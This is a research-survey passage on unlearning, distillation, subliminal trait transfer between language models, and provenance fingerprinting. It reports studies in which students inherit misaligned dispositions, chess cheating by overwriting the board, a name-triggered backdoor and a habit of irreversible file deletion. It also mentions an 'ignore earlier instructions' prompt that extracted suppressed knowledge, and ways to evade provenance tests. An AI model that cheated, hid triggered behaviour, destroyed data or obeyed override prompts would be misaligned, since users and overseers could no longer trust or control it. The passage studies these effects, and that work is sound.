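On TOFU's invented authors, the first estimate captured about 80 per cent of the true gap between a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and one retrained without the forget set. Across all the TOFU tests, the finished models came 3.7 times closer to the retrained model than those of the next-best method. Luong and Chen also report that the finished models stayed close to the retrained one under relearning attacks. However, their method needs a version of the model from before it learned the unwanted material. The only such version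 of A might be its random starting weights, and repairing a model from there would amount to retraining most of it.

For developers who can plan ahead, *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that its method of deleting designated weights also withstood relearning attacks.

Lee and colleagues point out that companies often distil their models anyway to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning first could add little to the cost. But whether that distillation removes the unwanted capability may depend on the student's starting weights. A student that starts as a pruned copy of a larger model, as Meta's smaller Llama-3.2 models did, inherits some of that model's weights, and the output-matching experiment gives good reason to think a suppressed capability could remain in them. Shared starting weights may also help hidden traits pass from a teacher to its student.

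### What D gets from A

Model D still descends from A through its teacher, B, but distillation changes how much of the dangerous skill remains. If the developer suppressed the skill thoroughly in B, the results for language and arithmetic suggest that D should have little of it and relearn it about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. D would then be much safer to release than B, even though B could look just as harmless in ordinary use.

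But the procedure can create a new link to the unlawful documents. Lee and colleagues distilled on all of the original training text, including the Korean text. If the developer of D did the same, B would process the unlawful documents again, and they would help train D directly. The developer can leave them out, but the three thousand lawful documents that teach parts of the skill are harder to find, so D's safety would depend on how little B's outputs on them reveal about the skill.

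The experiments measured whether students could predict Korean and do arithmetic, so they provide little evidence about whether D could reproduce particular passages. If B gives an unlawful passage only in response to a very unusual prompt, and nothing like that prompt appears in the distillation text, D has little chance to learn it. If B still gives the passage a noticeable probability in ordinary contexts, D may learn it from B's probabilities. Training D only on text that B generates would probably reduce this risk, but it would also give D less information about everything else.

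D might also have unwanted capabilities that nobody tried to suppress in B. Distillation passes on what the teacher shows, so a developer who never tested A for a second dangerous skill would have no reason to expect D to lack it. Lee and colleagues tried distillation into a completely new network only on models of 100 and 300 million parameters, and the unwanted skills were easy to define and made up a large part of the training. The dangerous skill in A came from a tiny fraction of its data and probably overlaps with useful knowledge, so it is more like the trees in the stories than like Korean.

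They also tested only relearning. *DUET* (2026) provides some evidence about prompts. Its teacher had not unlearned anything but was instructed to avoid questions about Harry Potter, and the student learned the teacher's behaviour by distillation. A prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised the teacher's score on those questions from 4.5 to 37.6, but raised the student's only from 6.0 to 7.3. This is encouraging for companies that let users send prompts but keep the weights private. Showing that the student had lost the knowledge would still take a relearning test.

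The co-author's personal account suggests that distillation might also help with a model that behaves safely while hiding a bad disposition, because the new network would learn the safe behaviour but not the disposition behind it. Lee and colleagues did not test this. The method would also require the teacher to behave safely throughout the distillation text, and the disposition might affect the teacher's outputs in ways that no reader would recognise.

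## Hidden traits that pass from teacher to student

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait by training on the teacher's outputs, even though those outputs have no apparent connection with the trait. A developer could therefore check every line of the training data, find nothing objectionable, and still end up with a student that has the teacher's bad disposition.

### Learning a preference from numbers

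Alex Cloud and co-authors described the best-known experiment in *Nature* in April 2026. They told the language model GPT-4.1 to have a favourite, such as owls or a certain kind of tree. This teacher then generated data containing only numbers, and the researchers trained a student on it. The student was a copy of GPT-4.1 without the instruction. According to Nature Asia's press summary, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student mentioned the teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time when asked. The figure was 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

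Later studies repeat the procedure on models that anyone can download. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue number sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550. They discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, trained student models on 10,000 of the rest, and asked them about their favourite animal in 50 different ways. Some replied with phrases such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

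The numbers don't seem to encode the trait in a way an outsider could read. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and co-authors asked other language models to judge the data, and also put many examples into a model's prompt, but neither method identified the trait. The numbers affect a student only if it trains on them.

The teacher can also get its trait from training, which is closer to provenance taint. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, fine-tuned a teacher on 400 questions and answers expressing a love of cats. After nine passes through the teacher's numbers, the student named cats in 19.2 per cent of its answers, which was a weaker effect than with a prompted teacher.

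A student can learn to mention the subject of a teacher's preference without learning whether the teacher loves or hates it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 per cent of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42 per cent) and far more often than the original model (8 per cent), so they had mostly learned to mention cats. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students of crimson-loving teachers named as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent for students of crimson-hating teachers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's.

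### Why a shared starting point helps

A short calculation shows how unrelated data can move a student towards its teacher. Suppose both start as the same model, and the teacher is made by adding *d*, a list of small changes, one for each weight. Let *J* be the table of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on each output. Because *d* is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by approximately *Jd*.

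The student starts with the original weights and trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its first step is

*s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where η is the learning rate and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The inner product of *s* and *d*, which multiplies the two changes to each weight and adds up the results, measures whether they point the same way:

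*d* · *s* = η*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

A squared length is never negative, so the first step never points away from the teacher. The calculation doesn't depend on the subject of the training data.

For example, a model with two weights and one output might have *J* = (3, 1) and *d* = (0.2, −0.1). Then *Jd* is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's first step is (0.15, 0.05), and its inner product with *d* is 0.03 − 0.005 = 0.025, which is positive. The student has therefore moved towards the teacher overall, although its second weight has moved away from the teacher's.

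The guarantee disappears if the student and teacher start from different weights. The student's outputs then depend on its weights differently, and its first step also has to correct differences between the two models that are unrelated to the trait. The inner product of that step with *d* can be positive, negative or zero. Weights in the same position also usually do different jobs in two networks that started from different random numbers, so *d* may have no connection to the trait in the student.

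Cloud and co-authors also demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and a few spare ones that its training ignored. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy only the spare outputs. Blank and colleagues report that three spare outputs were enough for the student to recognise more than half of the digits, compared with about 10 per cent by guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why this can work even if the student's inputs are only random noise. Both sets of outputs depend on the same earlier layers, so learning to copy the spare outputs also changes the digit outputs.

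This does not prove that a large language model will acquire any particular trait. The inner product can be zero or tiny, and a student can move towards its teacher overall without changing in the ways that produce the trait. The values in *J* also change during training, and Li and colleagues point out that the one-step calculation does not describe the many steps of real training. Most students train on text sampled from the teacher, which contains less information than the teacher's full outputs. If the teacher has only been given an instruction, it has the same weights as the student, so *d* is zero and the argument applies only if the instruction works much like a change in weights.

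In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how a student changes over many training steps. They scored each number sequence by how much more likely it was when the model had the trait instruction than without it, then measured how far training moved a student in the direction associated with the trait. For single sequences and single steps, the correlation between score and movement was weak, from 0.05 to 0.27. When they trained ten students on groups of sequences with different average scores, the correlation after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. Part of the increase comes from averaging, which removes noise, but the result still suggests that many small, unreliable effects can add up to a real change.

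### What carries the trait

Researchers have looked for the signal both in the numbers and inside the models. Schrodi and co-authors, whose work Amjith and colleagues summarise, traced it to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. After the same sequence, for example, a teacher that loves owls might write 412 and one that loves cats might write 415. Most of the transfer disappeared when they excluded these positions from the student's training. This result locates the signal but doesn't explain why learning these numbers gives the student the teacher's trait.

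Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that shift a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. They argue that an instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one by imitating the numbers the teacher generates. Almost nothing passed to the student when they removed the vector from a teacher but left the instruction in place, while the preference did pass when they added the vector without any instruction. Removing the corresponding change from a trained student eliminated more than half of its new preference.

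The theory also predicts which traits will pass from teacher to student. Steering could not make a Qwen model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and subliminal learning failed for the same four animals. The theory helps explain why the shared-start argument might apply to prompted teachers, since adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing a small set of weights.

But the explanation does not fit every case. Hadley and Gultepe found that students learned the teacher's vector when the teacher was steered but not when it was prompted, even when the students' preferences changed just as much. They used different models from Blank and colleagues and measured the vectors differently, so the disagreement is unresolved.

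Skills are even harder to reduce to a vector. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, a task that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered unrelated questions, and the researchers filtered digits and task-related words out of its responses. The table shows how much of the variation in the network's outputs each method predicted, where 1 is perfect.

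| Method | Inputs like those in training | Inputs between the training values |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Best steering vector at a single layer | 0.39 | 0.11 |

A simple linear formula scored 0.27 on the first kind of input, and the teacher scored 0.92. The student had learned something more general than the vector could express. It learned this only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. A student that trained on the generated text scored 0.00, although it learned to answer in the right format.

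In some models, the signal is partly in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted the first numbers in a biased teacher's answers. They made artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies, which removed any connection with the prompt or with neighbouring numbers. These sequences produced 40 to 92 per cent as much transfer as the real ones in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5 to 36 per cent as much in OLMo models with a billion parameters. Earlier experiments with larger chat models had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers probably matters more in those models.

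Hadley and Gultepe asked whether the link between animals and numbers has any meaning. A cat-loving teacher might write more nines, for example, because people say cats have nine lives. If so, random noise in the weights should weaken the link. When they added the same noise to teacher and student, the transfer instead became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. This suggests that much of the link is accidental structure in the weights, which the student can use because it has the same weights. They tried only one version of this test and acknowledge that it does not prove the cause.

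These accounts are largely compatible. Divergence tokens and frequencies describe the data, steering vectors describe a change inside the models, and shared accidental structure would explain why the data causes that change.

Researchers also disagree about how easily the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when it had the same standard system prompt as in training, and in 12.9 per cent without it.

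Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But Tang and colleagues did find transfer in a small Pythia model, so it doesn't require LoRA. A developer who trains all the weights of a large model may face less risk, though the evidence is too limited to rely on.

### Does the teacher have to be a close relative?

Cloud and co-authors found subliminal learning mainly when teacher and student were the same model. In June 2026, Blank and colleagues tested models with separate origins by training Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers and vice versa, using three animals in each direction. The rate at which students named the animal rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it fell in four of the six students. The researchers concluded that no transfer had occurred. A Qwen teacher with 7 billion parameters raised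 the rate for cats from 2.0 to 67.7 per cent in a student of its own size, but it did not influence Qwen models of other sizes.

Two other studies had similar results. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained a Nemotron student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student scored 9.5 per cent at counting letters, against 9.3 per cent for a control. Direct training raised its score to 80.9 per cent, so it was able to learn the task. Liu and colleagues tried all six teacher-student pairings of different models from Qwen, Llama and Gemma, using the sequences that should have affected the student most. In every pairing, less passed to the student than when both were the same model.

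Tang and colleagues reached a different conclusion in October 2026. They trained tens of thousands of small students on numbers from teachers that differed from the students in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, and found some transfer under every condition. The table shows some of their results.

| Relation of teacher to student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
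|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 points |
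| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal, compared with a matching control student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. A run counts as successful only if the student's probability is higher than that of every control. Some students would pass this test by luck. For Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, 5,010 runs succeeded, and the researchers estimated that chance would rarely produce more than 586.

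That is strong evidence that some transfer occurs between unrelated models, but it doesn't show that transfer is common or large. About four in five of those runs failed, and the median gain among the rest was only 0.8 points, though some gains were much larger, up to 61.1 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models tended to come from long training that damaged the student's general ability to predict text.

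The June and October findings therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Blank and colleagues ran a few tests under ordinary conditions, where a gain of 0.8 points would have been hard to see. Tang and colleagues searched widely enough to find small and rare effects. Both found that a student learns far more from a copy of itself than from a different model.

The table also shows that "the same starting weights" can mean two things. The usual experiment and the derivation both assume that teacher and student start as the same fully trained model. The models in the second row shared only their random initial weights and then trained separately. Sharing those weights still helped traits pass between Pythia models, but for OLMo, sharing the training text helped slightly more.

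Relatedness mattered much less when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and in 13 of the 30 it passed more strongly than from a teacher made from the student's own base model. But students trained this way learn the probability the teacher assigns to the word "bear" at every point, even in text that never mentions bears. When they kept only the ten most likely tokens and left animal names out of the training objective, a preference could still pass between identical models, but almost none passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the transfer between different models is therefore ordinary learning from visible probabilities, as in the example of the secret data centre.

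Tang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that deliberately poisoned text can survive filtering and affect models from other families.

### Misconduct, skills and images

Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a fondness for owls. Cloud and co-authors trained a student on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one disposed to harmful behaviour that its developers would not want. The student still produced harmful answers, even though they had removed numbers with negative associations. Liu and colleagues used a similar procedure, which raised a Qwen model's rate of malicious answers from 0 to 29.5 per cent. It had almost no effect on a Llama model (0.6 per cent), and the rate stayed below 1 per cent in all six pairings where the teacher and student were different models. When the researchers penalised movement during training in the direction associated with malice,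 the Qwen model's rate fell to 6.4 per cent.

Dubiński and colleagues tested models in a chess environment where they can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. They steered a teacher to cheat and trained three students on its predictions for number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of other teachers.

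They also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its predictions for number sequences answered in French to 23.5 per cent of such prompts and to none of the others, so a test without the trigger would have missed the backdoor. When students were trained only on numbers the teacher had generated, the effect needed 50 times as much data and peaked at 17 per cent.

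A teacher can also strengthen a skill that the student already has. When a student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions, without access to the teacher's probabilities, its score at counting letters rose from 27.3 to as much as 59.8 per cent. This could matter for models that have unlearned a skill, since they often retain part of it.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which are models that act by using software tools. They trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as listing records. A filter discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar. They trained the student on the remaining plans, then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a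 reversible action.

The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. The rate varied widely across three training runs (59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent). Part of the increase came from the style of the plans, which taught the student to act at once instead of investigating. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, chose a destructive action first in 6.9 per cent of trials. When agents could investigate first and their actions took effect, 33.9 per cent of the student's attempts ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 11.2 per cent for the control and 6.4 per cent for the original model.

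Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the tendency. The teacher's remaining plans were milder than the control teacher's, so imitation should have made the student more cautious. Their filter may have contributed, because it removed 39 to 84 per cent of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the control's. The student could then have learned something about deletion from which tasks remained. Larger models showed the effect even when the filter removed little, so the filter is not the whole explanation.

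Some of the tendency seemed to pass from Llama to a Qwen student, which chose destructive actions in 25.5 per cent of trials instead of 16.2. But the three runs ranged from 3.6 to 37.4 per cent, and Dang and colleagues ran their controls only for students of the same Llama model, so the increase could come from the style of the plans. This result is weak evidence against the rule that students learn most from closely related teachers. A backdoor version of the deletion habit did not pass to students, though the teacher in that test had learned its behaviour less thoroughly.

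A student can acquire a trait without training on anything its teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden trait only scored the student's own outputs, and training on those scores passed the trait on. A list of the student's training text would not include the judge, even though the judge's scores helped train the student.

The effect also reaches images. Amjith and colleagues used a Qwen model that handles both text and pictures, and trained the students only on numbers. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated pictures shifted towards the teacher's favourite thing. The researchers then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of pictures showing cats rose by 8.9 percentage points if the student's teacher favoured cats. When the teacher favoured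 a colour or an art style, the pictures hardly changed, although the students' representations had shifted. A trait can therefore be present in a model but appear in only some kinds of output.

### When distillation cleans and when it contaminates

These results seem to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that distillation made removed capabilities harder to recover, but the setups differ. Lee and colleagues used teachers that had largely stopped showing the capability and students that started from random weights. In the subliminal learning experiments, the teacher still has the trait, and transfer is strongest when the student starts from the same model as the teacher.

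| | Student starts as the same model | Student starts from independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher still has the trait | Often strong transfer | Usually little or no transfer through numbers |
| Teacher has unlearned it | Untested | Relearning is slow, often nearly as slow as after filtering the data |

No one has tested a student that starts as a copy of the teacher's original model, from before it learned the trait, and then trains on unrelated outputs that the teacher produced after unlearning. UNDO, the method from Lee and colleagues that uses less compute, comes close. But its student starts from damaged weights that could already contain remnants of the capability, so its results can't show whether the teacher's outputs transmitted any of it.

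The shared-start calculation does not settle what would happen. Suppose that learning the trait changed the weights by *d* and unlearning changed them by a further *u*, with both changes small. A student that starts from the original model takes a first step of η*J*ᵀ*J*(*d* + *u*), and the inner product of this step with *d* is

η(|*Jd*|² + *Jd* · *Ju*).

In the earlier example, *Jd* was 0.5 and η was 0.1. If unlearning changes the output by −0.1, the inner product is 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.02, and the student still moves towards the trait. If it changes the output by −0.6, the inner product is −0.005, and the student moves slightly away. The student's movement depends on whether unlearning cancelled the trait's effect on the unrelated outputs in the training data. A developer could not tell this by checking only that the teacher no longer shows the trait when asked.

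Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by fine-tuning them on invented documents. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference about as strong but substantially reduced how much of it the students acquired. The strength of a trait in a teacher's behaviour is therefore an imperfect guide to how much of it will pass on.

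An experiment could fill this gap by giving a model a trait, unlearning it, and then training fresh copies of the original model on number sequences that the unlearned model generates. The control students would train on sequences from a teacher that went through the same unlearning but never had the trait. Students might inherit the trait in suppressed form, so researchers would need to run relearning tests as well as ask the students about their favourite animals.

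Model D is less likely to inherit hidden traits because it starts from new random weights. If it trains only on text that B generates, existing evidence suggests it is unlikely to acquire much of a disposition that the text does not show. If it trains on B's full probabilities, more could pass. If the developer saves money by starting D from a model closely related to B, the results for random weights no longer apply.

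## Detecting a model's ancestry and detecting that something was removed

D is less likely to pick up hidden traits from B if its starting weights are unrelated to B's, but outsiders usually must rely on the developer's account of where a model's weights came from. A provenance test compares a suspect model with a source model to check whether the suspect descends from the source. It can miss a real descendant or wrongly match an unrelated model.

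Some tests look for a mark that the owner planted before release. For example, the owner might train the model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on suspect models. This doesn't work for models already released without a mark, and fine-tuning often destroys planted marks. Other tests use properties that a model has without anyone planting them.

Tests also differ in the access they need. A tester who has the suspect model's weights can compare them, or the hidden states they produce, with the source model's. A tester who can only send prompts to a company's service sees the answers and sometimes their probabilities.

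### The order of training as a fingerprint

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, developed a test that needs only the suspect model's outputs. A palimpsest is a parchment that was erased and reused but still shows traces of the old writing. Language models similarly keep traces of early training examples, though they memorize recent ones slightly better. A descendant of the source should therefore give slightly higher probabilities to examples that the source saw late. An independent model's probabilities should not follow that order, because developers usually shuffle their data before training.

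To run the test, the tester:

1. takes a random sample of the source's training examples and notes when the source saw each one;
2. gets the suspect's log-probability for each example;
3. subtracts the log-probability from an unrelated reference model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict;
4. ranks the examples by the result and compares this ranking with the training order;
5. calculates how often a random order would match at least as well.

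The comparison in the fourth step uses Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of examples and *d* is the difference between an example's two ranks. It is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random orders.

Suppose the source was trained on five documents in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the suspect's adjusted log-probabilities for them are −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The values rise with each document, so every *d* is 0 and ρ is 1. A random shuffle makes all 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders equally likely, so an unrelated model would match perfectly with probability 1/120, about 0.8 per cent. If two neighbouring documents were swapped in the suspect's ranking, Σ*d*² would be 2 and ρ would be 0.9. Four orders have that score and one matches perfectly, so an unrelated model would reach 0.9 or more with probability 5/120, about 4.2 per cent.

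In real models the correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With *n* examples, an unrelated model's correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√*n* by chance. For a million examples this is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten times the typical chance value.

The tester can set the rate of false matches by choosing a *p*-value threshold. If the developer shuffled the training data and the suspect model is independent of that training run, a threshold of 0.01 produces a false match in one test out of a hundred on average, whatever the data contain.

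Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, whose training data is public. They used 100,000 tokens of training text for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The *p*-value was at most about one in a hundred million in all but six cases. The three weakest results, with *p*-values above one in a hundred thousand, all came from small Pythia models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer might therefore escape detection by damaging the model.

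Long further training also weakens the signal. After an OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, the researchers needed 64 million tokens of queries to get a *p*-value below one in ten billion. After another model had trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, 256 million tokens of queries gave a *p*-value below one in ten thousand.

The test is much harder if the tester has only text that the suspect generated. One version counts phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data. With 640,000 tokens generated by an unmodified Pythia model, the median *p*-value was 0.3, which is not evidence of ancestry. With 19.2 million tokens, it fell to 0.0003. Another version repeats the end of the source's training with the data in new random orders, then checks whether the text is more probable under the source than under these copies. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model,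 640 tokens were enough for a median *p*-value of 0.0014, but the results varied widely. In experiments with tiny models, this version stopped working after the suspect was fine-tuned on only 1 per cent of the number of documents used to train the source.

All versions need the training order, which most companies keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that an owner could reveal the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles.

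The test could also help an inspector who doubts that a developer has retrained a model. Suppose the developer of A says it trained a new model from scratch, without the thousand unlawful documents and with the rest in a new random order. If the new model's probabilities follow A's old order, the claim is almost certainly false. The reshuffling is necessary because honest retraining in the old order would also produce a match. Kuditipudi and colleagues found a similar discrepancy by accident. Their results strongly suggest that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model popular with researchers, was trained on a different version of its dataset from the one in its documentation (*p* = 10⁻⁶⁰).

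### Fingerprints in weights and hidden states

Most other fingerprints measure how similar two models are, and the tester has to decide how much similarity is enough. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six fingerprints that need access to the inside of the suspect. Five of them are:

- PCS, which compares the weights in matching positions;
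- ICS, which compares combinations of weights that stay the same if someone renumbers the neurons;
- REEF, which compares hidden states for the same prompts;
- AttnDiff, which compares changes in attention, meaning how strongly the model draws on each earlier token;
- TrFP, the researchers' own method, which compares how much each layer changes the hidden state.

*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the attention method, which measures how a model's attention shifts when one word in a sentence changes, such as from "parallel lines never intersect" to "parallel lines always intersect".

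The table shows each method's lowest score for a real descendant after each kind of change, and its average score for unrelated models. Merging means combining the weights of several models into one.

| | PCS | ICS | REEF | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.508 | 0.016 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Pruning | 0.022 | 0.289 | 0.424 | 0.990 | 0.884 |
| Quantisation | Not usable | 0.007 | 0.725 | 0.982 | 0.829 |
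| Merging | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.994 | 0.800 |
| Unrelated models (average) | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.728 | 0.751 | 0.248 |

PCS scores for models made from Llama-2-7B by structured pruning were no higher than for unrelated models. Structured pruning removes whole parts of the network, so the remaining weights no longer line up with the original ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested versions of Llama-2-7B with only individual weights deleted, and all of them had PCS scores of at least 0.956. Whether a simple comparison of weights could connect C with A therefore depends on how the developer pruned the model.

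Renumbering the neurons is an easier way to defeat PCS, and it does not change what a model does. When Tang, Wu and colleagues did this to a Llama model, its PCS score against the original fell to 0.04, but its ICS score was still perfect.

REEF and AttnDiff instead make too many false matches. With a threshold of 0.5, REEF recognised every descendant but also matched all 672 unrelated pairs, and AttnDiff matched 71 per cent of them. PCS and ICS made no false matches, but PCS missed 8 per cent of descendants and ICS missed 6 per cent. TrFP made no errors, but the team that designed it ran the test and used only seven model families.

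Part of REEF's problem is its similarity formula, which is biased upward when each hidden state contains many more numbers than there are prompts. With 200 prompts and 8,192 numbers per hidden state, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, compared with 0.001 under a corrected formula. Even with the correction, seven unrelated language models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other. The same networks with random weights averaged 0.46, so training seems to make separate models more alike. When REEF used the corrected formula, a small Qwen3 model scored higher against a separately trained Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than against its own chat version (0.674).

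Zhang, Xu and colleagues report much better results for AttnDiff, with scores below 0.22 for unrelated models. But in their larger test, which used a threshold of 0.25, the precision and recall figures imply that 8 of 33 unrelated models scored above the threshold. The two teams used different models, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement. A threshold that works on one collection of models may not work on another.

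### Fingerprints in answers

Other methods can test a suspect model through its answers alone. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) checks whether the suspect makes the same unusual mistakes as the source, which is somewhat like catching students who copied in an exam. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps those on which the source reliably chooses the same wrong answer, however the options are arranged, while an unrelated model rarely does. Correct answers would be less useful, because any capable model might give them.

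The tester asks the suspect model the 40 best questions, each with the options in four different orders. For one Qwen source model, a related model made the same choice as the source on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

Stemma recognised 87.8 per cent of 98 related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 672 unrelated pairs as related. In a separate test with different system prompts, added documents and sampling settings, it recognised 93.5 per cent. The researchers did not test suspect models whose owners were trying to evade detection.

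*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called LLMPrint. It searches for strange prompts that make the source model slightly prefer one randomly chosen word over another, then checks whether the suspect model has the same preferences. The paper reports a high detection rate and almost no false matches on 693 fine-tuned or quantised versions of five models. The versions LLMPrint missed tended to have lost much of their general ability.

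Zhang, Safronov and Martin could not reproduce this success on their own models. They measured the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, which is 0.5 for a useless test. LLMPrint scored 0.516 and Stemma 0.967. They suggest that the older methods are sensitive to the formatting that chat services add to prompts. When they removed the formatting, a simpler method that compares models' next tokens rose to 0.988, above Stemma's 0.965. Stemma still did better when false matches had to be rare. Published accuracy figures are therefore not a reliable guide for a tester who does not know how a company formats its prompts.

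### Whether a distilled student counts as a descendant

Many of these tests are not designed to connect a student with its teacher. Hu, Jiang and colleagues count a model as derived only if someone made it by modifying the source, not if they trained it from scratch. By that definition D is unrelated to B, and a test that matched them would be producing a false positive.

Other studies report good results on "distilled" models, but the wording can mislead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B a score of 0.988 when comparing it with Qwen2.5-14B, which supplied its starting weights. The score is no evidence that anyone could identify DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher. Stemma's benchmark also groups distilled models with the models they started from. For example, it counts a Mistral model distilled from a DeepSeek one as a relative of Mistral.

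The study of response similarity in DeepSeek-R1's students did test for the teacher's influence. The palimpsest test could also count a student as a descendant, because it tests whether a model is independent of the source's training run, and a student is not. But the main palimpsest experiments covered only fine-tuned models and averages of them, so they do not show how much information about the training order passes through a teacher's outputs. That information would probably have the best chance of reaching D if D trained on B's full probabilities for A's original training text.

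### Signs that a developer removed something

An outsider may also be able to tell that a model has undergone unlearning, even without knowing what was removed. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the outputs of models before and after unlearning. It was more than 90 per cent accurate even when the prompts were unrelated to the removed material. The classifier could use either the model's scores for each token or just its written answers. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

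This accuracy is high, but most of the models a detector flags could still be false positives if few models have undergone unlearning. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have, and a detector classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag 9 of the 10, but also 99 of the other 990, so only about one in twelve flagged models has undergone unlearning. A detector for general use would also have to distinguish unlearning from ordinary fine-tuning.

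Perfect unlearning would leave no such signs. Under the definition based on ε and δ, with δ negligible, nobody could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one with an accuracy above

e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

if the two are equally common. For ε = 0.1, this is 52.5 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. The accuracy that Chen and colleagues report does not directly measure how far the models fell short of this, because they compared unlearned models with the originals. A retrained model would differ from the original too.

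It is more serious if an outsider can work out what the developer removed. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could pick out the forget set's items from a list of candidates. They tried four unlearning methods on 258 models and identified forgotten items with up to 99 per cent accuracy, though this best result does not mean that every method exposes its forget set.

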